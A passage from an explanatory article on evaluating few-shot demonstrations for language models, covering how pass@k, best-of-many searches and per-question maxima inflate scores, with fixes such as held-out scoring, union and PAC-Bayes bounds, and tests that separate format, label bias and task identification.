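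Random guessing also solves more problems when there are fewer possible answers or more tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guesser would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, far below the 61.6% in the table. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a base model on probability problems with only 30 different answers in the test set. The model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 tries.

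For this reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 tries. Pass@*k* is still a common measure of the limits of reasoning, and *AGPO* (2026) uses it this way.

Even without lucky guesses, pass@*k* with one prompt is not a firm limit. Yue and colleagues left out worked examples to keep the comparison fair, so their boundary is for zero-shot prompts. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2% with one try and from 30% to 35% with sixteen. The one-try increase was 35% of the one-try gain from training. Forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% with one try, but the base model's accuracy varied by about two points between runs, so the difference between the two openings may be partly noise.

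The mixture in the table is further evidence that a model's own pass@256 does not fully measure its abilities. At each step, Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' most likely next word or word piece. When these matched, the base model continued as usual. When they differed, about 4% of the time, the mixture used the trained model's choice. In 256 tries, it solved 6.1 percentage points more of the problems than the trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It also solved 5.9 points more than the base model, but that interval just includes zero. Zhang and colleagues say that the result does not show that training created new lines of reasoning, and that a limited number of tries cannot reveal everything a model can produce.

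### A fair control for the per-question best score

With 256 demonstrations, the model gets 256 chances at each question. To measure what the demonstrations contribute, an evaluator should compare the result with 256 samples from one fixed prompt. If the per-question best score is 80% and 256 samples from the fixed prompt reach 78%, changing the example adds little beyond repeated attempts. If they reach only 60%, the other 20 points are probably due to the variety of examples. Iter and colleagues do not report this control, so it is unclear how much of their 0.80 comes from varying the example and how much from repeated attempts.

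The fixed prompt could be empty, which tests whether examples add anything beyond repeated attempts. It could also contain the best single example, which tests whether changing the example from question to question adds anything beyond using that example for every question. Either control requires as many model calls as the original search.

An earlier test from algorithm selection used the same logic. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown considered identical copies of one program whose running time varies by chance. Choosing between the copies cannot help, yet the fastest of twenty runs looks much better than a typical run. They then tested 21 real programs, running each 50 times on 50 logic problems. By the usual method, which takes the best of one run per program, the virtual best solver averaged 5,961 seconds, including penalties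 for failures. When they instead chose the program with the best average on each problem, the time rose to 8,367 seconds. The single best solver took 21,350 seconds, so luck accounted for about 15% of the apparent advantage of choosing a program for each problem.

*Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) includes this correction in its definition of an oracle, which picks the program with the best expected result. An evaluator could do the same with demonstrations: ask each question several times with each demonstration, choose the one with the best average for that question, and score it on new samples. This removes the luck of individual samples, but it doesn't solve the problem of one demonstration that always produces "yes" and another that always produces "no".

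The closest existing test of the control varies instructions instead of worked examples. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 100 tries at each problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. With the same prompt every time, it solved 82.1% of the problems at least once. With varied problem-solving instructions, it solved 89.9%. Pieces of an irrelevant poem did no better than repeating the same prompt, at 81.6%. It is still unknown whether varied worked examples would help as much as varied instructions.

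Varied prompts can do better than trying one prompt twice, even when the average success rate is the same. Suppose one prompt solves a question 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If a single prompt solves the question 50% of the time, the chance that it fails twice is 25%.

The comparison also depends on how much randomness is used in generating the model's answers. If the model always picks the most likely next word, all 256 samples from the fixed prompt will be nearly identical and the control will look too weak. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried several levels of randomness on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks. The best result with varied instructions was still 3.9% higher than the best result with a fixed prompt. An evaluator could likewise try both methods at several levels and compare the best results.

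On yes/no questions, both methods may reach almost 100% with 256 tries, and the control would then show little difference between them, so it helps to compare them with fewer tries as well. The pass@*k* formula also works for demonstrations, where *n* is the number of demonstrations and *c* is the number that give the right answer. For the invented table at the start of this section, it gives 50% with one randomly chosen demonstration, 80% with two, 95% with three and 100% with all four.

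Another option is to require more than one success. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of questions that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. On a set of harder mathematics problems, their base model got 14.9% of the questions right in at least a fifth of its attempts, but 1.1% in at least four-fifths. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 22.7% and 12.0% at the same thresholds.

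The same idea can apply to demonstrations. In the invented table, every question has at least one demonstration that works. Four of the five questions have at least two, and only Q5 has three.

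## Why the best score overstates the best example

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 examples, each with a true accuracy of 60%, meaning that the model would answer 60% of all questions of a certain kind correctly when given that example. If an evaluator scores each one on 100 randomly drawn questions and reports the highest score, that score will probably be about 76%.

An example's score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. Some of the 1,000 scores land above 60% by luck and some below, and the search keeps the highest. The expected maximum of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 3.24 × 4.9, or about 16 points.

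This is the selection bias of the maximum, also called the winner's curse. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true quality. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a search over 100 equally good examples would still inflate the best score by about 12 points. It shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions would halve the 16 points to 8. Luck affects the per-question best score even more, because that score takes a separate maximum for each question.

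### Shared questions reduce the bias

The figure of 76% assumes that the examples' scores are independent. In an exhaustive search, every example faces the same 100 questions. If these are harder than usual, all the scores fall together, which doesn't help any example to win. Only the luck particular to each example inflates the maximum. If the scores of equally good examples correlate at *r*, the expected inflation is

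3.24 × 4.9 × √(1 − *r*) points.

At *r* = 0.75 this is about 8 points, so the best example appears to score 68%. The shared luck still affects that score, but is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rough guide to *r*. Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, the variance of the difference between two models' results on a question was usually close to the variance of one model's result, which implies a correlation of 0.5 if both models have the same variance. Two prompts for the same model should agree more often than two different models do. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the noise in scores for rewritten instructions given to one model. At 60% accuracy, its estimates would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.95.

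An evaluator can estimate the standard error from the search's own table of scores instead of borrowing a figure. If two equally accurate examples give different results on a share *D* of the *Q* questions, the standard error particular to each example is √(*D*/(2*Q*)). With disagreement on 12 of 100 questions, this is 2.4 points, which again gives an inflation of about 8 points.

### When some examples really are better

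Real examples differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the examples' true accuracies, and *e* the standard error particular to each example. If both the true accuracies and the errors follow normal distributions, the formula in Hu and Tang's paper implies that the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average example is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

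Suppose the average true accuracy is 60%, *s* is 3 points and *e* is 2.45 points, as in the case with *r* = 0.75. Then 60% of the lead is real. The table shows the expected results for corpora of different sizes.

| Examples searched | Best score in the search | True accuracy of the chosen example | True accuracy of the best example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 65.8% | 67.5% |
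| 1,000 | 72.6% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| 10,000 | 74.9% | 69.0% | 71.6% |

A larger corpus yields a better example here, but the overstatement also grows, from about 2 points to 6. The search also tends to miss the best example because a slightly worse one scored higher by chance.

The order of the last three columns does not depend on the normal distribution. The highest score in a search is, on average, at least as high as the best example's true accuracy, so the raw maximum tends to overestimate the corpus's true ceiling. The chosen example's true accuracy can't exceed that ceiling, so it tends to be an underestimate.

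An evaluator can estimate *e* from the disagreements between examples, then estimate *s*² by subtracting *e*² from the variance of the scores. Hu and Tang tested this kind of correction on instructions, choosing among up to four candidates at a time. With 16 questions, the winners' measured lead overstated their lead on new questions by 5.0 points on average, and the correction brought this gap to within 0.6 points of zero. Estimates from a single run were imprecise, which should matter less with 1,000 candidates. A few very bad prompts can also distort the correction, because they widen the spread of true accuracies without making the top candidates easier to tell apart.

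Their main experiment shows how large the bias can become with few questions. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current version. When they used 16 questions to compare versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 others. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These figures don't carry over directly to a single search, because the loops reuse their questions in every round and a single search compares many more candidates at once.

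Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures. They started it from a strong prompt and gave it 16 questions for choosing among prompts. The reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages by purpose, but the gains on new questions were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

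### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The calculations so far describe what happens on average. An evaluator may instead want a margin of error that holds for all the candidates, whichever one wins. Hoeffding's inequality provides this for a single example chosen in advance. If the questions are independent random draws, the chance that the example's score on *Q* questions misses its true accuracy by more than *t* is at most

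2*e*^(−2*Qt*²), where *e* is here the base of natural logarithms.

The chance that at least one of *N* examples misses by more than *t* is at most *N* times this. The step is known as a union bound, and it works even if the examples' scores are correlated. Setting the total equal to a small probability δ and solving for *t* gives

*t* = √(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*Q*)).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 23 points for 100 questions and about 5 points for 2,000. If the best score on 100 questions is 76%, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the winner's true accuracy is at least 53% and that no example in the corpus exceeds 99%, a range too wide to be of much use. Using 2,000 questions makes the margin informative, but the search then takes two million model calls.

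The number of examples matters much less than the number of questions. On 100 questions, the margin would be 14 points for one example chosen in advance and 30 points for a million examples.

#### Bounds that favour likely prompts

The union bound treats every candidate alike. PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter because they let the evaluator favour some candidates before seeing any scores. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The evaluator gives each candidate *d* a weight *P*(*d*), with the weights adding up to 1. In the simplest bound of this kind, the margin for *d* is

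√(ln(2 / (*P*(*d*)δ)) / (2*Q*)).

Equal weights of 1/*N* give the union bound again. Giving one candidate a higher weight narrows its margin but widens the margins of the others.

*Understanding Prompt Engineering May Not Require Rethinking Generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with short texts. Counting every possible text would make *N* enormous, so the paper uses a language model to give natural phrases more weight than random strings of words. For one set of hand-written prompts on ImageNet, a large image collection, the union bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 44.8%, and the PAC-Bayes bound guaranteed at most 31.9%. The actual error rate was 25.6%.

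Such bounds are much looser when data are scarce. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash recognise hate speech. They tightened the bound by using the language model to score how natural each prompt was after a sentence describing the task. Their best bound on the error rate was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of only 11.2% on test data.

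For a fixed corpus of 1,000 examples, weighting all possible texts in this way would make the guarantee worse. The union bound adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the logarithm in the formula, whereas this weighting adds 17.4 for the four-word prompt above and would usually add more for a full worked example, which is longer. The evaluator should divide the weight among only the examples in the corpus. Suppose the evaluator gives half of the total weight to 20 examples that did well with a cheaper model. On 100 questions, the margin for those 20 falls from 23 points to 19, while the margin for the other 980 rises to 24. This helps only if results from the cheaper model are good at predicting which example will score best.

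### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

A simpler remedy is to choose the example on one set of questions and score it on a held-out set. The luck that helped it get the top score in the search does not carry over to the new questions. In the table's case with 1,000 examples, the chosen example averages 72.6% on the search questions and 67.5% on the held-out questions.

Researchers usually keep test data separate so that a model cannot learn the answers in training. Here the model's weights never change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that, with prompts, separate test data keeps the selection process from biasing the final estimate.

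Held-out scoring adds relatively few model calls because only the winning example needs it. A thousand new questions take 1,000 calls, compared with 100,000 for the search, and give a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The held-out score estimates the quality of the chosen example, which may be worse than the best example in the corpus. In the table, the difference is 2.2 points. The held-out score can therefore support the claim that the model can do at least this well on such questions, allowing for standard error, but not the claim that no example in the corpus does better. The margin from the union bound can support the second claim if there are enough questions.

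An evaluator without extra questions can split the existing ones in half, find the example that scores highest on one half, and score it on the other. Repeating this with different random splits requires no more model calls, because the search has already scored every example on every question. The highest-scoring example may differ between splits, so the average measures the selection method rather than any one example.

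Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, compared ways of reporting the best prompt for eleven open-weight models, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was, on average, 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the mean of repeated held-out scores. The gap was larger, at 1.0 to 3.1 points, when the comparison was with a rule that spreads weight over several prompts instead of choosing one, but some of that gap is probably a real difference in quality. In their simulations of that rule, using five splits instead of one narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, and using ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

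To measure how much the winning example improves on zero-shot prompting, the evaluator should test both on the same held-out questions. Wang gives an example with HumanEval's 164 programming problems and models that solve about half of them. A difference has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant when the sets of problems are separate, but only 8 points when the problems are the same. Also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

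The held-out set gives an unbiased score only if the evaluator doesn't use it to choose the example. If the evaluator tried the ten leading examples on it and reported the best result, the selection bias would return, though on a smaller scale.

### The search uses many labelled questions

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho raised a different objection to choosing prompts by their scores. At the time, many researchers used large sets of labelled questions to choose a prompt, then often presented the results as evidence that a model could do a task after seeing only a handful of examples. Perez and colleagues asked how well a prompt would work if the researcher had only that handful of examples to choose it with.

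They tested nine models, from 82 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about twelve candidate wordings and five labelled examples. They compared the wordings using cross-validation, which hides each example in turn and checks how well the model predicts it from the other four. They also tried a related method based on data compression.

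The wordings chosen this way scored on average 5 to 7 points below the best, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. For the smaller models, up to 40 labelled examples did not clearly help.

The gap may be somewhat too large, because choosing the "best" wording by its test accuracy also inflates its score. Even so, the results show that someone with only a few labelled examples will often fail to find the best prompt. An exhaustive search avoids this problem by using hundreds of labelled questions, so its result shows what the model can do with one example in the prompt, rather than whether it can learn the task from one example.

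Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and count the labelled questions used to choose a prompt as part of the data. They also recommend reporting the number of test evaluations, ideally just one.

### Noise in the answers and differences between prompts

When a model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt can get different scores on the same questions. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separated this noise from real differences between system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before every question. Suppose the model answers one question *m* times under each of *N* prompts, and *p* is a prompt's true chance of producing the right answer. The expected variance of the measured success rates is

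(1 − 1/*N*) × the average of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* + the variance of *p* across the prompts.

Measured success rates vary partly because the answers are random and partly because the prompts differ in quality. If sixteen prompts each have a 50% chance of success and each is tested with eight answers, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 17 points even though the prompts are equally good.

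Gao and colleagues generated sixteen system prompts and collected 128 answers per question under each. On training questions for IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, most of the variance came from real differences between prompts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, most of it came from randomness in the answers, so a search on a task like AIME needs more answers per question to find the best prompt.

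Collecting more answers to the same questions does not entirely remove the selection bias. The formula treats the questions as fixed, so a prompt that happens to suit them counts as a better prompt. Detecting this requires testing the prompt on new questions.

Adding questions also made the real differences between prompts smaller, because a prompt that helped with one question often hurt with another. On AIME, the differences shrank faster than the noise. On such a task, the best single example may score only slightly above a typical one, even if choosing the right example for each question would help a great deal.

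Gao and colleagues responded by training a model to write system prompts using only the few questions on which prompts differed most. Training on two AIME 2024 questions produced prompts that averaged 54.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 47.0% for the original model. Another pair gave 50.1%, and two attempts with a single question gave 47.8% and 45.0%.

On IFBench, training on fewer questions raised the training score more and the test score less. Training on one question raised the score on that question by 38 points but the test score by only 0.3. Training on all 64 questions raised the training score by 15 points and the test score by 4.4. A small set of questions may help an optimiser find a direction, but it gives a poor estimate of the model's ceiling.

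#### A real gain from an untypical example

A best score can mislead even when luck in the questions contributed little to it. In the video question-answering study by Ahmad and colleagues, the example behind the 16-point gain came from a pilot, and the average gain over all five examples was about 6 points.

The first example's lead was not due to chance in the test questions, since its accuracy on a separate set was within two points of its original accuracy. A held-out test from the same dataset would have confirmed the lead. But it would have been wrong to treat 16 points as the usual benefit of adding one example.

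The gain also failed to carry over to MSVD-QA, a dataset where most correct answers are single words. The same example lowered accuracy there by 4.6 points. The grading model's leniency may have affected both figures, but they still show that a held-out score indicates accuracy only on questions like those in the held-out set.

### How the best score grows with the corpus

A best score means little unless readers know how many candidates were tried. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) pointed out that the expected best result from training neural networks depends on how many the researchers train. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of attempts or the computing time. An evaluator can make the same plot for demonstrations, with the number of examples searched on the horizontal axis.

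If *F*(*y*) is the probability that a randomly drawn example scores at most *y*, the best of *k* independent draws scores at most *y* with probability *F*(*y*)^*k*. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) uses this relation to put confidence bands around the curve of best score against *k*.

With a finished search, the evaluator can calculate the curve directly. Sort the *N* scores from lowest to highest and call them *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, where *n* = *N*. The expected best score among *k* different examples is

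the sum, for *i* from *k* to *N*, of *s*ᵢ × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For scores of 50%, 60% and 70%, the expected best of two is 66.7%. Allowing the same example to come up twice would give 64.4%, which is too low. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the estimator in *Show Your Work* is biased and derived an unbiased one.

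This curve includes the selection bias. For the 1,000 equally good examples at the start of this section, it would rise from 60% to about 76% if their scores were independent. The evaluator should therefore plot a second curve from held-out scores. For each *k*, the evaluator draws many random sets of *k* examples, chooses the best example in each set using half of the questions, and averages the winners' scores on the other half. If only the first curve rises, the gains from a larger corpus are mostly luck. If both rise, more examples of the same kind would probably help.

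A flat curve suggests that more examples of the same kind would add little, as when Agrawal and colleagues enlarged their pool tenfold and gained only 0.5 BLEU points. But a rare example, even of the same kind, could still score much higher. If one example in 5,000 brought out an ability that the others did not, a random corpus of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing no such example. The curve could then be almost flat and still be well below the score the missing example would achieve.

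The curve also provides no information about prompts from outside the source of the corpus. For example, a thousand short solutions may all score about the same while one long solution would score much higher, and sampling more short solutions would not reveal this.

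## What one good example gives the model

If the winning example keeps its lead on held-out questions, the gain in score is real, but the model may still be no better at the task itself. A worked example can show the model how to write an answer, which answers are acceptable and what the question asks for. It can also make the model favour one answer or change how it reasons. To find out which happened, an evaluator can alter one feature of the example and score it again. Each test takes one more pass through the questions, which uses little compute compared with the search.

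### The form of the answer

A scoring program usually looks for particular words. If it looks for "not entailment" and the model writes "no, that doesn't follow", the answer counts as wrong even though the model judged the sentences correctly. An example that ends with "not entailment" can fix this for every question.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the gain from demonstrations comes from such repairs. They sorted each answer into one of three groups:

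- an allowed label in a form that the program recognises
- an allowed label in a form that it does not recognise, such as "none-entailment"
- anything else, such as "neutral" when the only choices are positive and negative

They then compared each question's group with and without demonstrations. Take the earlier invented case, where the best example raises accuracy from 40% to 66%, and suppose there are 100 questions. The gain might break down like this:

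| Answer without the example | Questions | Right without it | Right with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised label | 65 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Unrecognised form | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Outside the allowed labels | 25 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 66 | 26 |

Only the 5 points in the first row clearly come from choosing better between the labels, which Long and colleagues call discrimination. Those 5 points are a net gain, so perhaps 12 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong.

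They applied the method to four models of the time, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on nine classification datasets, with five random demonstrations in each prompt. Every model gained from labels and format on every task, and these gains made up much of the total. The effect on discrimination was unstable, with at least one model getting worse on every dataset and all four getting worse on hate speech and topic classification. An instruction that listed the allowed labels worked about as well as the demonstrations.

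This accounting may understate discrimination. When an answer moves from outside the allowed labels to the right label, it attributes the whole gain to the label set, although the demonstrations may also have helped the model choose. Some of the gain may also be luck, since random guessing between two labels would get 12 or 13 of the 25 questions in the third row right on average.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by making badly formatted answers impossible. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) asked open-weight models to grade English and Slovenian texts by reading level, and restricted the output to valid levels. When the models answered without reasoning first, one example of each level still raised the rank correlation with the correct levels by 0.080. Better formatting can't explain this gain, and neither can a uniform shift towards higher or lower levels,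 which would leave the ranking unchanged. The examples probably helped to show where each level begins and ends. Written definitions helped in a similar way, since the average correlation for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.598 to 0.465 without them. The datasets had between 3 and 13 levels, so the prompts with examples contained more than one demonstration.

### Examples with random labels

Giving an example a random label leaves its format, its subject and the set of labels intact, but breaks the link between question and answer. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped only marginally when the examples had random labels. Accuracy depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. When the model had no other way to know the labels, even replacing them with random English words worked better than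 leaving them out.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, used random labels to study unsupervised elicitation, which tries to bring out a model's abilities without using correct answers. They asked base Llama 3.1 models to judge three kinds of claim as true or false: that a proposed solution to a GSM8K problem is right, that one of two replies in the Alpaca dataset is better than the other, and that an answer to a question about a common misconception is correct. Two randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples.

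On Alpaca, prompts with one randomly labeled example came within one point of the accuracy of prompts with several correctly labeled examples. The random label was wrong about half of the time, so it could hardly have taught the model which replies people prefer. The example more likely showed the model that it should compare the replies and answer with "True" or "False".

GSM8K gave a different result. Half of the proposed solutions in the test were right, so the zero-shot score of about 51% was close to guessing. Random labels raised accuracy to roughly 61% with four examples and then stopped helping, while true labels kept helping, up to about 68% with sixteen examples. Of that 17-point rise, about 10 points needed no correct labels and about 7 did. True labels may have made the task clearer, for instance by showing that a well-written solution with a wrong result counts as false. They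 may also have taught the model something about checking arithmetic. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

The same study also fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 examples. Its best method without true labels used the model's own predictions as labels and required them to be logically consistent. This recovered 91 to 99% of the improvement that true labels gave. With about 30,000 examples, training on true labels gained roughly another 10 points, but the methods without true labels mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the larger training runs probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting abilities it already has.

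Random labels can also reduce accuracy. On a fourth dataset, where the task was to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, they made the model significantly less accurate than it was with no examples. Zero-shot accuracy was already about 75%, compared with about 78% with many correctly labeled examples. The model had little confusion about the task to clear up, so the wrong labels mostly misled it.

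An evaluator can test how much a winning demonstration's correct answer matters by replacing it with a wrong one and scoring the demonstration again. Long and colleagues found that incorrect labels reduced discrimination but left the gains from format and label names almost unchanged. If the score barely changes, the answer's correctness contributed little. If the score falls, the drop probably overestimates that contribution, because a wrong answer can also lead the model toward other wrong answers.

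### A bias towards one answer

A demonstration can also change how readily a model gives a certain answer. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) asked three models to find Turkish idioms of one kind, such as "give inspiration" (to inspire), as opposed to literal phrases such as "give a pen". The test had 49 sentences with such an idiom and 98 without. The researchers first gave the models only an instruction, then added one idiomatic and one literal sentence for each verb pattern. They call the second prompt one-shot, although it contains several demonstrations.

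Because two-thirds of the sentences had no idiom, a model could get 67% accuracy by always answering no. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of idioms the model finds and the share of other sentences it correctly rejects, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The last column is calculated from the error counts that Karakaş and Şimşek report.

| Model and prompt | Idioms found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
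|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no examples | 6% | 3% | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, with examples | 84% | 18% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, no examples | 12% | 11% | 63.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, with examples | 49% | 2% | 81.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0% | 3% | 64.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with examples | 88% | 62% | 54.4% | 62.8% |

For Llama, accuracy fell by 10 points while balanced accuracy rose by 14. A search that ranked prompts by plain accuracy would rank the empty prompt higher, even though Llama found no idioms with it. The evaluator should therefore choose the measure before the search, and should usually avoid plain accuracy when the test is unbalanced.

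Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that the examples mainly moved each model's threshold for answering yes, without uniformly improving its grasp of the idioms. This could explain much of Llama's results, since it found more idioms but also raised far more false alarms. It can't fully explain Qwen's results, because a lower threshold would have increased false alarms too, and Qwen's fell from 11 to 2 while it found four times as many idioms.

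Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a model that could rank the sentences perfectly but almost never answered yes would still score about 50%. If the evaluator can see the probabilities behind the answers, a better check is to pair every idiom with every ordinary sentence and count how often the idiom gets the higher probability of a yes. Moving the threshold does not change this count. If an example raises accuracy but not the count, it has only shifted the model's bias.

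The same kind of example can correct a bias in one model and create one in another. In the inference study by Dikaios and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had a zero-shot bias on MNLI that affected about 14% of its answers, and an entailment example brought its label proportions close to the correct ones. Gemma 2 had almost no such bias zero-shot. Only 1.4% of its answers would have had to change label to match the correct proportions, but this rose to at least 6% after an example with any of the three labels. Mistral showed no significant sensitivity to the example's label on any dataset.

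In the most severe case, Phi-4-mini collapsed into predicting a single label. Its zero-shot F1 score on MNLI, averaged over the three labels, was 0.51, whereas a model that always predicts the same label scores about 0.17 if the three are equally common. The collapse was not a formatting error, because the scoring considered only the permitted labels.

### Which task is meant

Many of these effects fit one explanation, in which the model uses the example to infer which of the tasks it already knows it should do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, set this out as a calculation. Write θ for a task that the prompt might be asking for, including the format of its answers. In simplified form, the probability of an answer is

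the sum, over all tasks θ, of P(answer | θ, question) × P(θ | example, question).

The first factor is how the model would answer if it assigned all its probability to one task, and the second is the probability it actually assigns to each task. In this account, a demonstration changes only the second.

Suppose a base model sees a film review with no instruction. It gives a 20% probability to the task of naming the reviewer's opinion and 80% to other tasks, such as continuing the review. If it names the opinion correctly 90% of the time when it attempts to, its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Now add the example "Subpar acting", labelled Negative. Suppose that this label has a 50% chance of following if the task is to name the opinion, and a 0.5% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right task becomes

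(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.005) = 96%.

Accuracy rises to 87%, although the model is no better at judging reviews than before.

Accuracy in this calculation can't exceed 90%, however good the example is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that if the examples leave any doubt about the task, the predictions are worse than those of an ideal classifier that is given the task. If this account is right, the best-single-example score estimates how well the model does once it is clear which task the evaluator wants done. Many examples should then score close to the maximum, since any clear example would identify the task.

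An earlier result by Xie and colleagues required an unlimited number of demonstrations and strong assumptions about how text is generated. Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that a finite number can be enough if they are chosen well. For each task, they add a few new tokens to the model's vocabulary and train only these to represent the task. They then select the candidate examples that make the task's tokens most probable. Examples chosen with a model of under a billion parameters improved the results of larger models, on average across eight GPT models and eight classification datasets.

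This supports the account but does not prove it. An example that makes the task clear usually makes the format clear too, and θ covers both. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of language, which is at best approximately true.

To separate the task from the format, one can use an example from another task with the same kind of answer, such as a yes/no geography question before yes/no medical questions. If it helps as much as a medical example, the gain came from the format or from something equally general. If it helps less, the difference measures what the medical example contributed beyond that. In a related control for their study of harmful demonstrations, Qiu and colleagues replaced some of the film reviews in the prompt with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, and stated the task beside every example. They concluded that their reworded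 reviews did not do harm simply by making the task harder to recognise.

They explain the harm with nearly the same formula, except that θ also covers assumptions about the questions, such as which features matter and how to treat distracting details. A correct example can suggest the right task but the wrong assumptions. In their mathematics examples, they added irrelevant figures, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about counting them, without changing the steps or the answer. In logic problems, they added irrelevant facts and reordered the premises. Both kinds of change could lower accuracy substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

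The account explains little about tasks that are new to the model, since none of the tasks it knows fits them. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested models that read both images and text on invented categories, whose labels they could not have memorised. As examples accumulated, some models stayed accurate on familiar tasks but could not learn a new rule from the examples and relied on what they knew from training. For such models, a demonstration may do little more than select a known task.

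### How much one example can settle

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of this inference, which it calls hypothesis collapse. A learner considers *m* rules equally likely, then sees one example that fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ *m* bits to zero. With 1,024 rules, the example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, as much as ten yes/no questions that each halve the remaining rules.

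One example with a yes/no label can remove 10 bits of uncertainty by narrowing 1,024 rules to one, even though such a label removes at most one bit on average. For "yes" to leave a single rule, the other 1,023 must all predict "no", so the learner would have given "yes" a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The label would almost always be "no", which eliminates one rule and removes about 0.001 bits. The average over both outcomes is about 0.01 bits. A yes/no label removes one bit on average only when half of the rules predict each answer.

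Donoway and colleagues write that the mutual information between the label and the rule, which is the average reduction in uncertainty, can be as large as log *m* even when the label's own entropy is small, but mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either quantity. Their formal result also assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the rules divide evenly among the possible labels. Both can be true only if there are as many rules as labels. The basic point still holds, because a single observation can settle far more than the average one.

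This matters for an exhaustive search because it tries every candidate, including the one in a thousand that might rule out the wrong interpretations of the task. Examples with longer answers can also narrow down the task more on average, since a worked solution could have taken a vast number of forms and a yes/no label only two. In practice, an example usually makes some interpretations much less likely rather than eliminating them completely, as in the film review calculation.

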